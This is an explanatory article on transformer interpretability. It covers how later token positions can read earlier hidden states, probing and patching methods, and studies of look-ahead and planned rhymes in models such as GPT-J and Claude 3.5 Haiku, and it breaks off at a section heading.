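# Plans and unchosen alternatives in a transformer's earlier hidden states, and whether later positions can read them

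## How later tokens can read what was computed at earlier ones

Almost all current large language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer produces text one token (a small unit of text) at a time, and for each token it computes a stack of internal vectors. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside trained networks, has found that these vectors can represent words a model has not yet written, chess moves a network has not yet played, and options a model did not take. When people ask a model why it wrote something, it answers from a later point in the text, so its answer can draw on the actual causes of the earlier word only if the model can still read the vectors that held them. The transformer's architecture determines which vectors it can read, but experiments are needed to find out whether it uses them.

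### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models split text differently. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, needs four tokens for "Colosseum" (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). A token's position is its place in the sequence. The model turns the token at each position into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is called the hidden state. Researchers also call it the residual stream at that point, because each layer adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it.

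A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, then processes the result. As DeLise and Cromelin (2026) point out in *Thinking Outside the Box*, attention is the only operation that mixes positions, so information can move from one token to another inside the network only through attention. In language models, attention is also causal, meaning that a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

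After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. A sampling step then draws one token and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. The model computes these probabilities at every position, including those in the user's prompt, where they have no effect because the next token is already there.

In each layer, the model's attention mechanism computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state at every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the matches into weights, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of past tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) describes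 how the model writes a token's entries once and reads them at every later step.

### The reading rule

Write h(i, l) for the hidden state at position i after layer l, in a model with L layers, and h(i, 0) for the vector of the bare token before any layer has worked on it. Layer l takes the states that layer l − 1 left behind, at position i and at every earlier position, and produces

h(i, l) = F(l)[ h(1, l − 1), h(2, l − 1), …, h(i, l − 1) ],

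where F(l) covers the attention and the MLP of that layer. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, write the standard transformer in essentially this form. The rule follows from the index l − 1 on the right-hand side.

Attention in layer m reads the states that layer m − 1 produced at earlier positions. A later position j therefore reads h(i, l) in layer l + 1, and the first state at j that h(i, l) can affect is h(j, l + 1). The effect can then pass only to higher layers, because each layer works on the output of the one below. Going through intermediate positions does not let it reach a lower layer at j, because each move to another position takes another layer. So h(i, l) can affect the states h(j, m) with j > i and m > l, and no others at later positions. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) defines the same relation in terms of the receiving state, which can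 draw on earlier positions only at layers below its own.

Later positions can read any hidden state with at least one attention layer above it, which excludes the top layer's output, h(i, L). Reading h(i, L) would require a layer L + 1, which doesn't exist. The model uses h(i, L) to compute the probabilities for the next token and then discards it. Wang and colleagues note that this output never enters the cache.

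Later positions can read an earlier token's hidden state only through the cached keys and values, which are linear projections of that state. *InfoFlow KV* (2026) gives the key for layer m as W_K h(i, m − 1) and the value as W_V h(i, m − 1), where the matrices W_K and W_V are fixed in training. A projection can drop information, and some designs compress heavily. DeepSeek-V2 stores, for each token and layer, one vector of 512 numbers plus 64 that help encode position. So the rule gives an upper limit on what later positions can read, but which layers they draw on in practice is an empirical question.

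An experiment by DeLise and Cromelin shows that the route carries more than the identity of tokens. They gave five open models a secret code followed by filler text, and kept only the newest 512 positions in the cache, so that the code's entries eventually dropped out. The models then had to pick the code from four candidates, where guessing gives 25 per cent. At the first point where the code's entries were no longer available, Muse Glimmer 30B still chose correctly in every trial, Mistral 7B in 97 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 82 per cent. Two small Qwen models chose correctly in 47 and 32 per cent. In the successful models, states at later positions held information about the code that the tokens at those positions did not contain.

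### An example with four layers

Suppose a model has four layers and the prompt is "Bread and", with one token per word. Position 1 holds "Bread" and position 2 holds "and". The model computes h(2, 4), the hidden state at position 2 after layer 4, turns it into probabilities and samples "butter", which becomes the token at position 3.

| Layer l | What h(1, l) can reach at later positions | What h(2, l) can reach at later positions |
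|---|---|---|
| 0 | positions 2 and 3, layers 1 to 4 | position 3, layers 1 to 4 |
| 1 | positions 2 and 3, layers 2 to 4 | position 3, layers 2 to 4 |
| 2 | positions 2 and 3, layers 3 and 4 | position 3, layers 3 and 4 |
| 3 | positions 2 and 3, layer 4 | position 3, layer 4 |
| 4 | nothing | nothing |

The model predicted "butter" from h(2, 4), the state at the position of "and". At position 3, it starts from the bare token "butter" and predicts what comes next. The reasons for a token are therefore found one position to its left.

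Later positions can't read h(2, 4) itself, but layer 4 at position 3 can read h(1, 3) and h(2, 3), the states from which h(2, 4) was computed. A later position can thus repeat some of that last step, but only in its own last layer, where the result can influence only the next token. It can also start from the lower layers and work out again what would plausibly follow "Bread and". That may well give the right answer, but it is a reconstruction that a second reader of the same text could also make.

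Later positions can read a result only in layers above the one that computed it. In a model with 80 layers, a result that first appears at layer 70 can be read only by layers 71 to 80, no matter how many tokens later. Models sometimes fail at questions that need two steps, such as where the author of a certain novel was born, because they complete the first step too late to leave enough layers for the second. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) cites an experiment in which Biran and colleagues inserted the late result into an earlier layer, which corrected up to 66 per cent of such failures.

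### The sampled token as the only way down

Information can get from the top of the stack back to the bottom through the sampled token. The state h(i, L) determines the probabilities, the sampling step draws a token, and that token enters the next position as h(i + 1, 0), where every layer can work on it. This route is narrow because a choice among V possible tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 for a vocabulary of 100,000. By comparison, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each occupies 65,536 bits of memory, though not all of that is usable information.

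A sampled token doesn't carry the probability it was drawn with. Suppose "butter" had a probability of 60 per cent and "cheese" 30. If "butter" is drawn, the next position receives the same input as it would have if the probability had been 99 per cent. The draw is also partly random, unless the software always takes the most probable token. The hidden states computed before a random draw don't determine which of the two words comes out, so part of the reason for "butter" may be the random number used in the draw.

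Many tokens together can carry much more information than one, which makes written reasoning useful to a model. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, observe that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps in a transformer has to pass through its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, erased that text before open reasoning models answered mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

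Standard transformers have this bottleneck, but several groups have built transformers without it. Tang and Lu added connections from high layers at one token to low layers at the next. With these connections, the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd number of ones rose from 54 per cent, barely above chance, to 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues feed the whole top state back in alongside the sampled token, and their models match or approach ordinary ones trained on about one and a half times as much text. In such a model, later positions could read the state used to choose an earlier token.

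### Five methods and their limits

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from a hidden state, such as a word's part of speech. If it succeeds on fresh examples, the information is probably present in the state. Belinkov (2021) cautions in *Probing Classifiers* that this inference needs a check, because a powerful probe may simply memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed training the same probe on random labels and subtracting that score from the real one. If the difference is small, the real score reflects the probe more than the model. The logit lens, a related tool that needs no training, applies the model's own final conversion step to the hidden state at a middle layer and lists the tokens closest to that state. Neither tool can show that the model uses the information it finds.

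Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from another run, to see whether the output changes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". When they copied in the layer-20 state from the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the model answered "Paris", although the logit lens on that state had ranked "France" first and "Paris" third. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Copying a state from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the state is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on the state. The two tests can give different results when either of two components can produce the behaviour, because restoring one is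 enough to bring it back but breaking one doesn't remove it.

Patching tests only what differs between the two prompts, and the size of its effect depends on the rest of the network. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) used both directions of patching to rank attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. The two rankings were almost identical when the prompts differed by a single word (a rank correlation of 0.996), but the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium on a task about completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers also disagree about patching only part of a state. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that Makelov and colleagues got such patches to work through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation, and that Wu and colleagues questioned whether this happens often.

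Steering pushes the model towards a concept by adding a chosen direction v to the hidden state h with strength α, giving h + αv. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* uses a close variant. When asked to think of a sport and then name it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer", but it answered "Rugby" when the researchers replaced the direction for soccer with the one for rugby. A successful intervention shows that the direction can control the output, but not that it did so in the undisturbed run, since a strong push may take the model into states that it never reaches by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) counts this among the main risks of all such interventions.

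A feature is a direction in activation space that tends to represent one concept. Researchers find features with an auxiliary model, either a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a hidden state from a small number of active directions, or a transcoder, which approximates an MLP in the same sparse way. They label each feature, usually by looking at the texts on which it is active, and can remove or amplify specific features. But the labels are interpretations, and because the reconstruction is only approximate, the features don't capture everything the model computes.

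An attribution graph maps which features raised or lowered which others, and the output, on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, building the graph on a replacement model in which transcoders stand in for the MLPs. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* computes such graphs and includes "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to capture. A graph can suggest a mechanism, but researchers then have to test it by intervening on the real model. Graphs need particular care when used to answer questions about layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model that cross-layer transcoders, a common type, can turn a deep chain of steps into a sum of shallow ones, which gives the right output but misrepresents how the model computed it. The first graphs also took the attention pattern as given, so they did not explain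 why a later position attended to particular earlier ones. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added a method for explaining attention patterns.

### Encoded information and used information

Experiments have found a large gap between what a state encodes and what the model uses. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes in an image. In the last layers, probes could read the total count from image patches containing shapes with over 90 per cent accuracy, yet activation patching of those states left the answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but copying a shape's state from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2. The reading rule partly explains this, because the network takes its answer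 from one special position, and a state above the last attention layer cannot reach that position.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar split in a language model, where an accurate probe put much of its weight on features that had little effect on the answer. The probe predicts whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct will answer "True" or "False". They broke the model's state into features and ranked them twice, by how closely they aligned with the probe and by how strongly the answer responded to them. The tops of the two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their features. Removing the shared features flipped up to 27 per cent of answers. Removing an equal number that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random ones flipped 1 per cent.

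### Present, used, readable

A state that seems to hold a plan or a rejected option raises three questions. The first is whether the information is present, which a probe or a lens can establish. The second is whether the information causes the output, which requires patching or steering to establish. A position and layer that pass both tests for some later output form a planning site. The third is whether later positions can read the state, which in principle they can at any layer l below L. To show that a later position does read it, researchers have to change the earlier state while holding the written tokens fixed, because otherwise the effect may have travelled through the sampled word.

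The answers are independent of one another. In the bread example, h(2, 3) might encode "cheese" as an unchosen alternative, a continuation that the model represented but did not produce. Layer 4 at position 3 could then read "cheese" even if it had played no part in producing "butter". If "cheese" had first appeared in h(2, 4), no later position could have read it from that state.

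## Predicting the next few tokens of ordinary text from one hidden state

A language model is trained only to predict the next token, but its hidden states also contain information about later tokens, even in ordinary text that gives the model no obvious reason to plan. Several studies have measured how much information there is, and others have investigated why it is there.

### Future Lens

Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Future Lens*, made the first systematic attempt to read several tokens ahead from a single hidden state. They used GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, and looked up to four tokens ahead, counting the next token as one. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They wanted to know whether a state like the one at "in", which has to produce "New", also contains "York" and "City".

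The simplest method was a linear probe, tested in two versions. One mapped the hidden state directly to a score for every token in the vocabulary. The other predicted the top-layer state that GPT-J would compute one or more positions later, then used GPT-J's own final step to convert that prediction into a token. The two versions performed about equally well.

In the second method, the researchers ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and replaced the state at its last position with the state from "in" at the same layer. If GPT-J continued with "New", the transplanted state had carried that information into the new context. To test for "York", they appended "New" to the unrelated prompt and looked at the next prediction.

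An unrelated prompt may be bad at drawing the information out, so the third method replaced it with a learned prompt of ten artificial token vectors. The researchers kept GPT-J's weights fixed and optimised these vectors separately for each layer to make the model's predictions after the transplant match its original predictions as closely as possible.

The learned prompt worked best, recovering the token two ahead in more than 48 per cent of cases at its best layer. A bigram baseline, which is a table of which token most often follows which, scored 20.1 per cent. The other methods scored much closer to the baseline. At layer 14, when the last token in the context was at least four characters long, the learned prompt scored 52 per cent, the linear probes 24 and the fixed prompts 18. Accuracy fell slowly with distance. For names of several tokens, it was 44 per cent at two tokens ahead, 42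 at three and 37 at four. Pal and colleagues found that such names were no easier to predict than other text. The model's confidence made a larger difference. Two tokens ahead, the learned prompt was right 26 per cent of the time when confidence was below 30 per cent, and 95 per cent of the time when it was above 90 per cent.

The learned prompt's accuracy for later tokens peaked at layer 14 of 28, whereas its accuracy for the next token peaked at the last layer. The reading rule explains part of this difference, because a state transplanted at layer 28 cannot influence the later position where GPT-J predicts "York". The peak therefore marks where the information is both present and still usable by later positions. Higher layers might encode the later tokens just as well, but this method could not detect it.

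The study's design also inflates the results somewhat. Pal and colleagues tested only on contexts where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable passages. The transplant methods also supply the intermediate tokens, so when GPT-J predicts "York", it has both the transplanted state and the word "New", while the linear probes have only the state. Some of the learned prompt's lead may come from that extra word. The bigram baseline partly accounts for this at two tokens ahead, but the study has no such baseline for three or four tokens ahead, where the model is given two or three tokens of the true continuation.

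Engineers have since used this information to speed up text generation. *Your LLM Knows the Future* (2025) describes training a model to fill in several masked future tokens at once. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) describes getting draft tokens from a model without further training, and cites Pal and colleagues to explain why this should work.

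### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons a hidden state can contain information about a later token. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help with later ones. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that help most with the next token also help with later tokens, so the model needs no extra computation to provide them. For instance, a feature for New York City would favour "New" now and "York" one token later.

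Pre-caching can arise even though each prediction concerns a single token, because of how training assigns credit. During training a model predicts every next token in a passage, and each position j contributes a loss ℓ_j, a penalty for its prediction. The states at position i affect ℓ_i, and through attention they also affect the losses at all later positions. Training changes the weights according to the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the total loss. If ∇_i stands for the gradient with respect to the weights as position i uses them, the total is

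∇ℓ = Σ_i ( ∇_i ℓ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∇_i ℓ_j ).

The first term trains position i to predict its own next token, and the second trains it to be useful to later positions. Wu and colleagues call training without the second term myopic training. A myopic model still reads its earlier states, but errors at later positions never change how it computes them. The myopia gap, which is the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one, measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

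To confirm that transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues built a task that requires it. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x_n and the result of a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. On tails it has to return x_n. On heads it has to return

sin(10x_{n−1}) + sin(10x_{n−2}) + … + sin(10x_{n−10}).

The model can do this by computing sin(10x_n) at every position in layer 1 and adding up the ten earlier sines in layer 2. Otherwise, layer 2 would have to compute ten sines at once, which is very hard for a single small layer.

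With p at 0.3, the ordinary model reached a loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always outputting zero. In the ordinary model, linear probes found sin(10x_n) in the state after layer 1, where layer 2 at later positions can read it. The probes could not have computed the sine from x_n, because the two have almost no linear relation. The ordinary model learned to pre-cache even with p at 0.01, when about 90 per cent of the sines it prepared were never needed.

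In this task, the model stores information for computing a later output. That output is not yet determined, because it also depends on numbers and a coin flip the model has not received, so even clear pre-caching need not amount to a plan.

Wu and colleagues found much less pre-caching in language. They trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40, while a model that could not read any earlier position reached only 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context, so breadcrumbs explain nearly all of that benefit at this size. The researchers also estimated how much preparing for later tokens worsens an ordinary model's next-token predictions. A model that read its past states from the ordinary model, but was trained only to predict the next token,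 reached a loss of 3.26, an improvement of only 0.02.

Wu and colleagues also compared models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and found that the myopia gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upwards. They started these runs from ordinary pretrained models because training the larger ones from scratch would have needed more data, so the gaps are not directly comparable with GPT-2's. The largest model they tested is small by current standards, and how much the biggest models pre-cache remains an open question.

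### Why a state may contain more than its own prediction needs

In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found a far larger myopia gap than Wu and colleagues did. They trained tiny models on simple children's stories, and the loss was 3.29 for myopic models and 2.53 for ordinary ones. The two groups used different texts and also blocked the gradient differently. Wu and colleagues still let errors at later positions train the weights that turn an earlier state into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues blocked that as well, which handicaps a myopic model more. Their myopic models still encoded parts of speech and grammatical roles about as well as the ordinary ones, but pre-caching contributed to a broader feature that tracked how far into the story a passage came.

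Rofin and colleagues also describe a source of surplus information that they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at some positions also runs at others, where it may be useless. They studied a transformer trained on the board game Othello and could decode even the squares that made no difference to the next legal moves from its states. Decoding was less accurate for these squares than for the squares that did matter. Pre-caching and circuit sharing both contributed to the surplus in this model. A probe may therefore find information that the model needs neither for the current prediction nor for later ones.

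They then tested whether pre-cached features explain the look-ahead that Pal and colleagues had found. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, they removed one feature at a time at one position and measured the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next one. They counted features with a high ratio as pre-cached. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five further ahead from a single state. These maps relied less on the pre-cached features than on features that mainly served the next token. This favours breadcrumbs as the explanation for look-ahead in ordinary text. But the result is only a correlation, and a linear map can miss information that the model's own layers can extract, as GPT-J's layers did with the learned prompt.

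If each hidden state has to serve both the next token and later ones, the two jobs might compete. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a transformer that has an extra position after every token. The token's own position stores information for later, and the extra position makes the prediction. This lowered the loss at every model size tested, by 0.042 at 53 million parameters and by 0.068 at 1.7 billion.

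Much of that gain came from the additional computation. Monea and colleagues also trained a control model that had the extra position but used it for both jobs, and the advantage over this control stayed at about 0.02 at every size. So the two jobs seem to compete a little, but the growing gain at larger sizes is not evidence that they compete more. The design also affects what a model could later recover about its own choices. The extra positions hold the final steps towards each prediction, but later positions can read them for only 64 tokens before the software discards them. An ordinary transformer keeps the keys and values from the position that made each prediction.

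### Reading a whole response from the end of the prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They took the state at the end of a prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained small MLP probes to predict six properties of the full response:

- the number of tokens in it
- the number of steps in the solution to a mathematics problem
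- which of four animals would appear in the continuation of a story
- which option the model would choose after first explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a hard multiple-choice question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement would match the truth

The tests covered four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base models. The probes beat chance on all six properties, even on prompts from datasets they had not been trained on.

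The models have 28 or 32 layers. The probes predicted the length and the number of steps best from middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option best from late layers. For the two properties that concern correctness, accuracy was about the same at every layer after the first few. Later positions could in principle read all of these states except those at the last layer.

Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most of the chat models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than either. Models are rarely asked to count tokens, but the result shows that a hidden state can contain information about a response that the model doesn't output when asked for it.

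Dong and colleagues call their finding response planning but leave open whether the states they probed influence the response. At least some of their results have a simpler explanation. Hard mathematics problems take more steps than easy ones, and both people and models get them wrong more often. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the problem's difficulty in the state, even if the model has not yet determined anything about its answer.

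### From decodable to planned

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that successful decoding is not enough to establish planning. One of their counterexamples is a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. They reserve the term "planning" for a representation that causes a particular later word or idea to appear (forward planning) and also shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning).

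Suppose a model gets each number by adding two to the one before. A probe on the hidden state at "6" could predict "12", three tokens ahead, with perfect accuracy just by learning to map 6 to 12. But that state encodes only the 6, and the model computes 12 only when it reaches 10.

Interventions can mislead in the same way. If a researcher replaces the state at "6" with the state from "20", the model writes 22, 24 and 26. The swap changes the number three tokens later, but it does so through the written 22. If the researcher makes the same swap and then forces the next token to be 8, the model continues with 10, as it would have without the swap.

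The transplant test used by Pal and colleagues holds the intermediate tokens fixed, but the counting model would still get a perfect score on it. With "8" appended to the unrelated prompt, the model writes "10" whichever state was transplanted. A bigram table would also get a perfect score, and only that comparison would reveal that the transplanted state had contributed nothing. Ordinary text is less regular, but it is full of set phrases and names in which a few words largely determine the next few. Pal and colleagues found very high accuracy when GPT-J was confident, which such phrases could explain at least as well as planning could.

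Hanna and Ameisen also ran a causal test on the story task used by Dong and colleagues. They gave models the first sentence of a story, asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the state at the end of the prompt. For Llama-3 8B, the probes scored between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer but the first, on an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1. This confirms that the animal is decodable, although the signal appears in much earlier layers than the late peak Dong and colleagues reported for this kind of content. Because the signal is already strong in the second layer, it may come largely from the wording of the story.

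They then took pairs of prompts that had led to different animals. At the last position of one prompt, they replaced the states at all layers with those from the other. If those states determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. In every model they tested, the switch happened less than 10 per cent of the time, and in most cases the animal did not change.

This is good evidence that the end of the prompt does not hold a firm decision about the animal, but it does not rule out a plan at other positions. The rest of the prompt still contained the original story, and the model could have read a choice stored there or made the same choice again from the same words. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that the model planned the animal because the text before it does nothing to prepare for it. One continuation introduces "a small, curious fox", but many animals are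 small and curious, so a model could write those words before picking the animal.

### How far ahead ordinary text is predictable

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, measured how quickly this kind of predictability declines with distance. As a control for their experiments on rhyme, they had three open models, Qwen3-32B (64 layers), Gemma-3-27B (62 layers) and Llama-3.1-70B (80 layers), continue random passages from the Pile, the text collection GPT-J was trained on. At each layer they trained linear probes to predict the token k positions ahead, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five.

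Accuracy fell steadily as the probes predicted tokens further ahead. At eight tokens ahead, probes at every layer of all three models did no better than a unigram baseline, which ignores the hidden state and always guesses the most frequent tokens.

The result is a lower limit on what the states contain, because Ma and Rui trained their probes on only 1,000 passages, and in GPT-J the learned prompt recovered about twice as many tokens as linear probes did. The result also does not contradict that of Dong and colleagues, whose probes only had to choose among four animals, regardless of where the animal appeared in the sentence. Ma and Rui's probes had to identify the exact token at an exact distance, which is much harder when a sentence can be worded in many ways.

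When the same models wrote rhyming couplets, probes at the end of the first line predicted the last word of the second line, which came eight tokens later on average. They did so far better than the probes on ordinary text did at that distance. But the rhyme narrows down the last word for anyone who has read the first line, so this comparison alone can't show that the models had chosen the word in advance.

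## The planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

To show that a model has chosen a rhyme in advance, researchers have to find the choice inside the model, change it, and check that the line changes to match. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They prompted it with "A rhyming couplet:" and the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it,". Picking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

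### Improvisation and planning

A model could write this line in two ways. If it improvised, it would start the line without regard for the rhyme and wait until after "like a starving" to look for a last word that rhymes with "grab it" and makes sense there. If it planned, it would come up with one or more possible last words before starting the line, then write the line so that one of them fits at the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so we can't tell from the text alone which one the model used.

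According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers set out to show that Haiku did not plan. They expected to find two parallel paths, one for rhyme and one for meaning, that came together at the last word.

### The features on the newline

Lindsey and colleagues built the attribution graph with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features and traced the causes of "rabbit" backwards. They found, however, that an important group of features was active on the newline after "grab it,". A newline is a token with its own position and hidden states, and this one comes just before the second line.

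In the graph, features at the position of "it" activate features for words that rhyme with "it". These rhyme features activate features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidate features then strengthen "say rabbit" features at the position of "starving", where Haiku predicts the last word.

The candidate features seem to be the same ones that are active when Haiku reads those words. A "rabbit" feature on the newline therefore doesn't prove that Haiku planned the ending, because a line about a carrot could activate it through its subject alone. The "habit" feature is harder to explain that way, because the word's only obvious link to the first line is its sound. Its presence suggests that Haiku had already computed possible rhymes.

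### Changing the state at the newline

The graph describes a replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by steering the features at the newline in Haiku itself. In one set of tests, they kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and measured the probability of different endings. In another, they sampled 500 complete second lines from Haiku per test and estimated how often each last word occurred.

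| Change at the newline | Most likely endings after "like a starving" | Most frequent last words when Haiku writes the whole line |
|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, all others about 1% or less |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
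| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10%, monkey 9% | glee 14%, see 5% |

With the rest of the line held fixed, suppressing the "rabbit" feature cut the probability of "rabbit" as the last word from 81 to 2 per cent. Suppressing the rhyme features reduced the activity of both candidate features to less than a tenth of normal, as the graph predicted, and the most likely endings no longer rhymed with "grab it".

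In the last two rows, the most likely endings after "like a starving" are all animals. The rhyme is lost or changed, but the endings still name things that could be starving. The last position therefore adds its own constraint on meaning, as the improvisation hypothesis predicted, and combines it with what it gets from the newline.

Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a feature by setting it to minus ten times its normal activity, or minus fifteen times in the fixed-line test with "green". This is a much stronger intervention than removing the feature, so the results don't measure how much of the normal probability of "rabbit" depends on the newline state.

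### Writing towards the planned word

The effects on the last word are evidence of forward planning. The researchers also looked for backward planning, in which the planned word shapes the words before it, by computing a second graph for the word "like". In this graph, the same "rabbit" features on the newline activate features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". These comparison features raise the probability of "like".

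The researchers then fixed only the words "His hunger was" and suppressed "rabbit" at the newline. Haiku's continuation changed from "like a starving rabbit" to "a powerful habit". The two continuations differ from the first word, well before the rhyme. If Haiku had selected a rhyme only at the end of the line, suppressing one possible rhyme should not have affected "like".

The tests with "green" support the same conclusion. When the line was fixed, the three most likely endings all finished in "green", with a combined probability of 41 per cent. When Haiku could write the whole line, 73 per cent of lines ended in "green", although the researchers had injected the feature at only a third of the strength. "Green" fits badly after "like a starving", but Haiku can write a different line that leads up to it, such as one ending in "the garden's green". Anthropic points out that the new lines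 make sense but no longer rhyme, so the injected word overrode the rhyme scheme.

Some of the other lines mention the colour without ending on it, including one about whether something was "green or red". The injected feature therefore also made "green" more likely as a topic. The same could be true of "rabbit", since one of the normal lines begins "Like a rabbit" and ends in "have it". Some of the influence on intermediate words may therefore come from the topic rather than from a planned ending.

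### The position sweep

Lindsey and colleagues also tested whether the effect of steering depends on its position. At each position in turn, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit", injected "green", and measured the probability of "green" as the last word. Steering had an effect only at the newline. This fits their observation that the planned-word features were active only there.

The result rules out the explanation that the injected feature merely pushed Haiku to output "green" as the next token. If it had, steering should have worked best at "starving", directly before the last word, but steering there had no effect.

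Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, criticises the sweep for using a single poem, reporting no baseline probability and relying on one hand-picked feature per condition. In one of the small open models that Jacopin tested, choosing a different feature changed the size of the effect almost ten-thousandfold. Jacopin also objects that the original study gives no steering strength, which is true of the sweep and the 25-poem test described below, but not of the other interventions. Without the strength used in the sweep, it is unclear whether stronger steering at another position would also have worked.

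### How the plan reaches the last word

Haiku predicts "rabbit" from the position of "starving", where the planned-word features are not active. Information from the newline could reach that position through attention or through the written words. The words could carry it because a plan to end in "rabbit" makes "like a starving" more likely, and those words then make "rabbit" more likely.

In the fixed-line tests, the written words were the same in every condition, so they could not have transmitted the change. It must have reached the position of "starving" through attention, either directly from the newline or through states at the positions in between. In the sweep, steering the same features at those in-between positions had no effect, so they probably did not relay the change, but other features could have.

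In this couplet, later positions read the plan from the newline's hidden states, so by the reading rule those states must lie below the last layer.

### The test on 25 poems

To see whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. In one poem, without an injection, it had continued a line about the moon's gentle light with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", its line ended in "a lone white rabbit".

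The lack of a baseline for this test matters little, because very few lines about moonlight would end in "rabbit" anyway. The 70 per cent success rate may include some near misses, since one of the lines printed among the successes ends in "a timid hare".

In Haiku, the injected word usually came at the end of the line. In the small open models Jacopin studied, injecting a word at the newline tended to make it the first word of the line and left the rhyme unchanged. This suggests that Haiku treats a word represented at the newline as a possible ending, not just as a word to output soon.

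The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku follows a word that researchers have planted, not how often it plans by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. They suggest that their transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or that Haiku may not always plan.

### What the tests show about "habit"

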